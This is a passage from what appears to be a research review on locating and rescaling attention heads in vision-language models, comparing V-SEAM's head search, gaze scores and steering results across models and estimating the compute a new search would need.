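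Kadir and Sonntag also repeated their stricter test with photographs on two other models, using 20 random sets per list. The search that used descriptions and the question's tokens, which had worked best in Qwen3-VL-8B, gave necessity scores of 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Both scores are less than half the original but higher than those of all the random sets. Searching with panel positions instead of descriptions had also found heads that mattered in Qwen3-VL-8B, but it failed in both other models, including the smaller one from the same series.

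Steering results were less consistent. Steering the heads found from the question's or answer's tokens had a strong effect on InternVL3.5-14B, with scores of 0.23 to 0.38, but almost none on Gemma-4, Ovis1.5 or Qwen3.5. In a separate test on InternVL3.5-8B, steering 20 heads chosen by the gaze score did no better than steering random ones (0.006 compared with 0.003). Gandikota and Bau report 62.7 percent, which may be higher because they steered 140 heads. With 25 heads they reached only 14 percent, less than with random heads.

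In Ovis1.5, 100 heads chosen by the gaze score steered the comic descriptions well but scored only 0.049 on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The number of heads doesn't explain this difference. The task is a more likely explanation, and it may also explain the conflicting results in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Does the edit raise accuracy elsewhere?

Finding the heads that a model depends on doesn't show that rescaling them will improve its answers. The evidence that V-SEAM's rescaling rule raises accuracy comes from LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on questions with short answers. Other edits have helped newer models. MACI, for example, reduced errors in five models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, but it removes heads only when it detects a false premise. MACI's results make it more plausible that editing heads can help newer models, but they don't test V-SEAM's scaling factors.

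Even if the rule removes the same share of mistakes in a more accurate model, accuracy will rise by less. V-SEAM removed 35 percent of LLaVA's mistakes on the GQA questions. In a model that gets only 4 percent of such questions wrong, removing the same share would raise accuracy by 1.4 points.

Negative heads would also be harder to find in a more accurate model, because V-SEAM identifies them from the model's mistakes. LLaVA gets 16.4 percent of the questions wrong, so about 1,200 questions yield 200 mistakes. At an error rate of 4 percent, it would take 5,000 questions to get as many. Harder questions would provide more mistakes, but Wang and colleagues excluded many of the obvious candidates, such as counting, sorting and multi-step inference. Kadir and Sonntag did use a counting benchmark, but they masked heads and didn't try to improve the answers.

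V-SEAM is also harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning, because it scores each head by the probability of one answer token immediately after the question. If the model first writes several hundred words, masking a head may change those words, so the researcher has to generate the whole text again for every head. Kadir and Sonntag avoided this by switching off Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning, but the heads they found may not be the ones that matter when the model reasons normally.

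### What a new search costs

V-SEAM needs one masked run for each head on each question, so the compute it requires grows with both the number of heads and the size of the model. The table shows what repeating the search with all 12,647 GQA questions would require.

| Model | Heads | Masked runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 13.0 million |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,152 | 14.6 million |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | 20.2 million |
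| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4,096 | 51.8 million |

The search needs about 3.6 times as many runs on Qwen3-VL-32B as on the 8-billion-parameter version, and each run takes roughly four times as much computation, so the total computation is about 14 times as large. Wang and colleagues, who used two 32-gigabyte graphics cards, say that the computation required limits the use of their patching method on larger models.

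Some of this computation is avoidable. Masking a head in layer 20 changes nothing in the layers before it, so a researcher can save the earlier states and restart from layer 20. If the heads are spread evenly over the layers, this cuts the computation by about half. Using a fifth of the questions would cut the remainder by 80 percent, and in LLaVA such a sample kept most of the gain. The search for gaze heads takes far less computation, with 3,000 ordinary runs for 500 comic strips regardless of how many heads the model has. However, it doesn't separate helpful heads from harmful ones.

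All these methods also require reading and changing the model's internal states while it runs. Researchers can do this with open-weight models. If a company offers a model only through an interface that accepts images and text, outsiders can measure its mistakes but can't score or rescale its heads.

A full search may not be necessary for a new model in a family that has already been studied. A researcher could start by masking only the 20 heads on the old model's lists for a task. On V-SEAM's 1,950 spatial questions, this would take 39,000 masked runs, compared with about 2 million for all 1,024 heads. If those heads have the expected effects in the new model, the researcher can test the rescaling directly, and otherwise run the full search.
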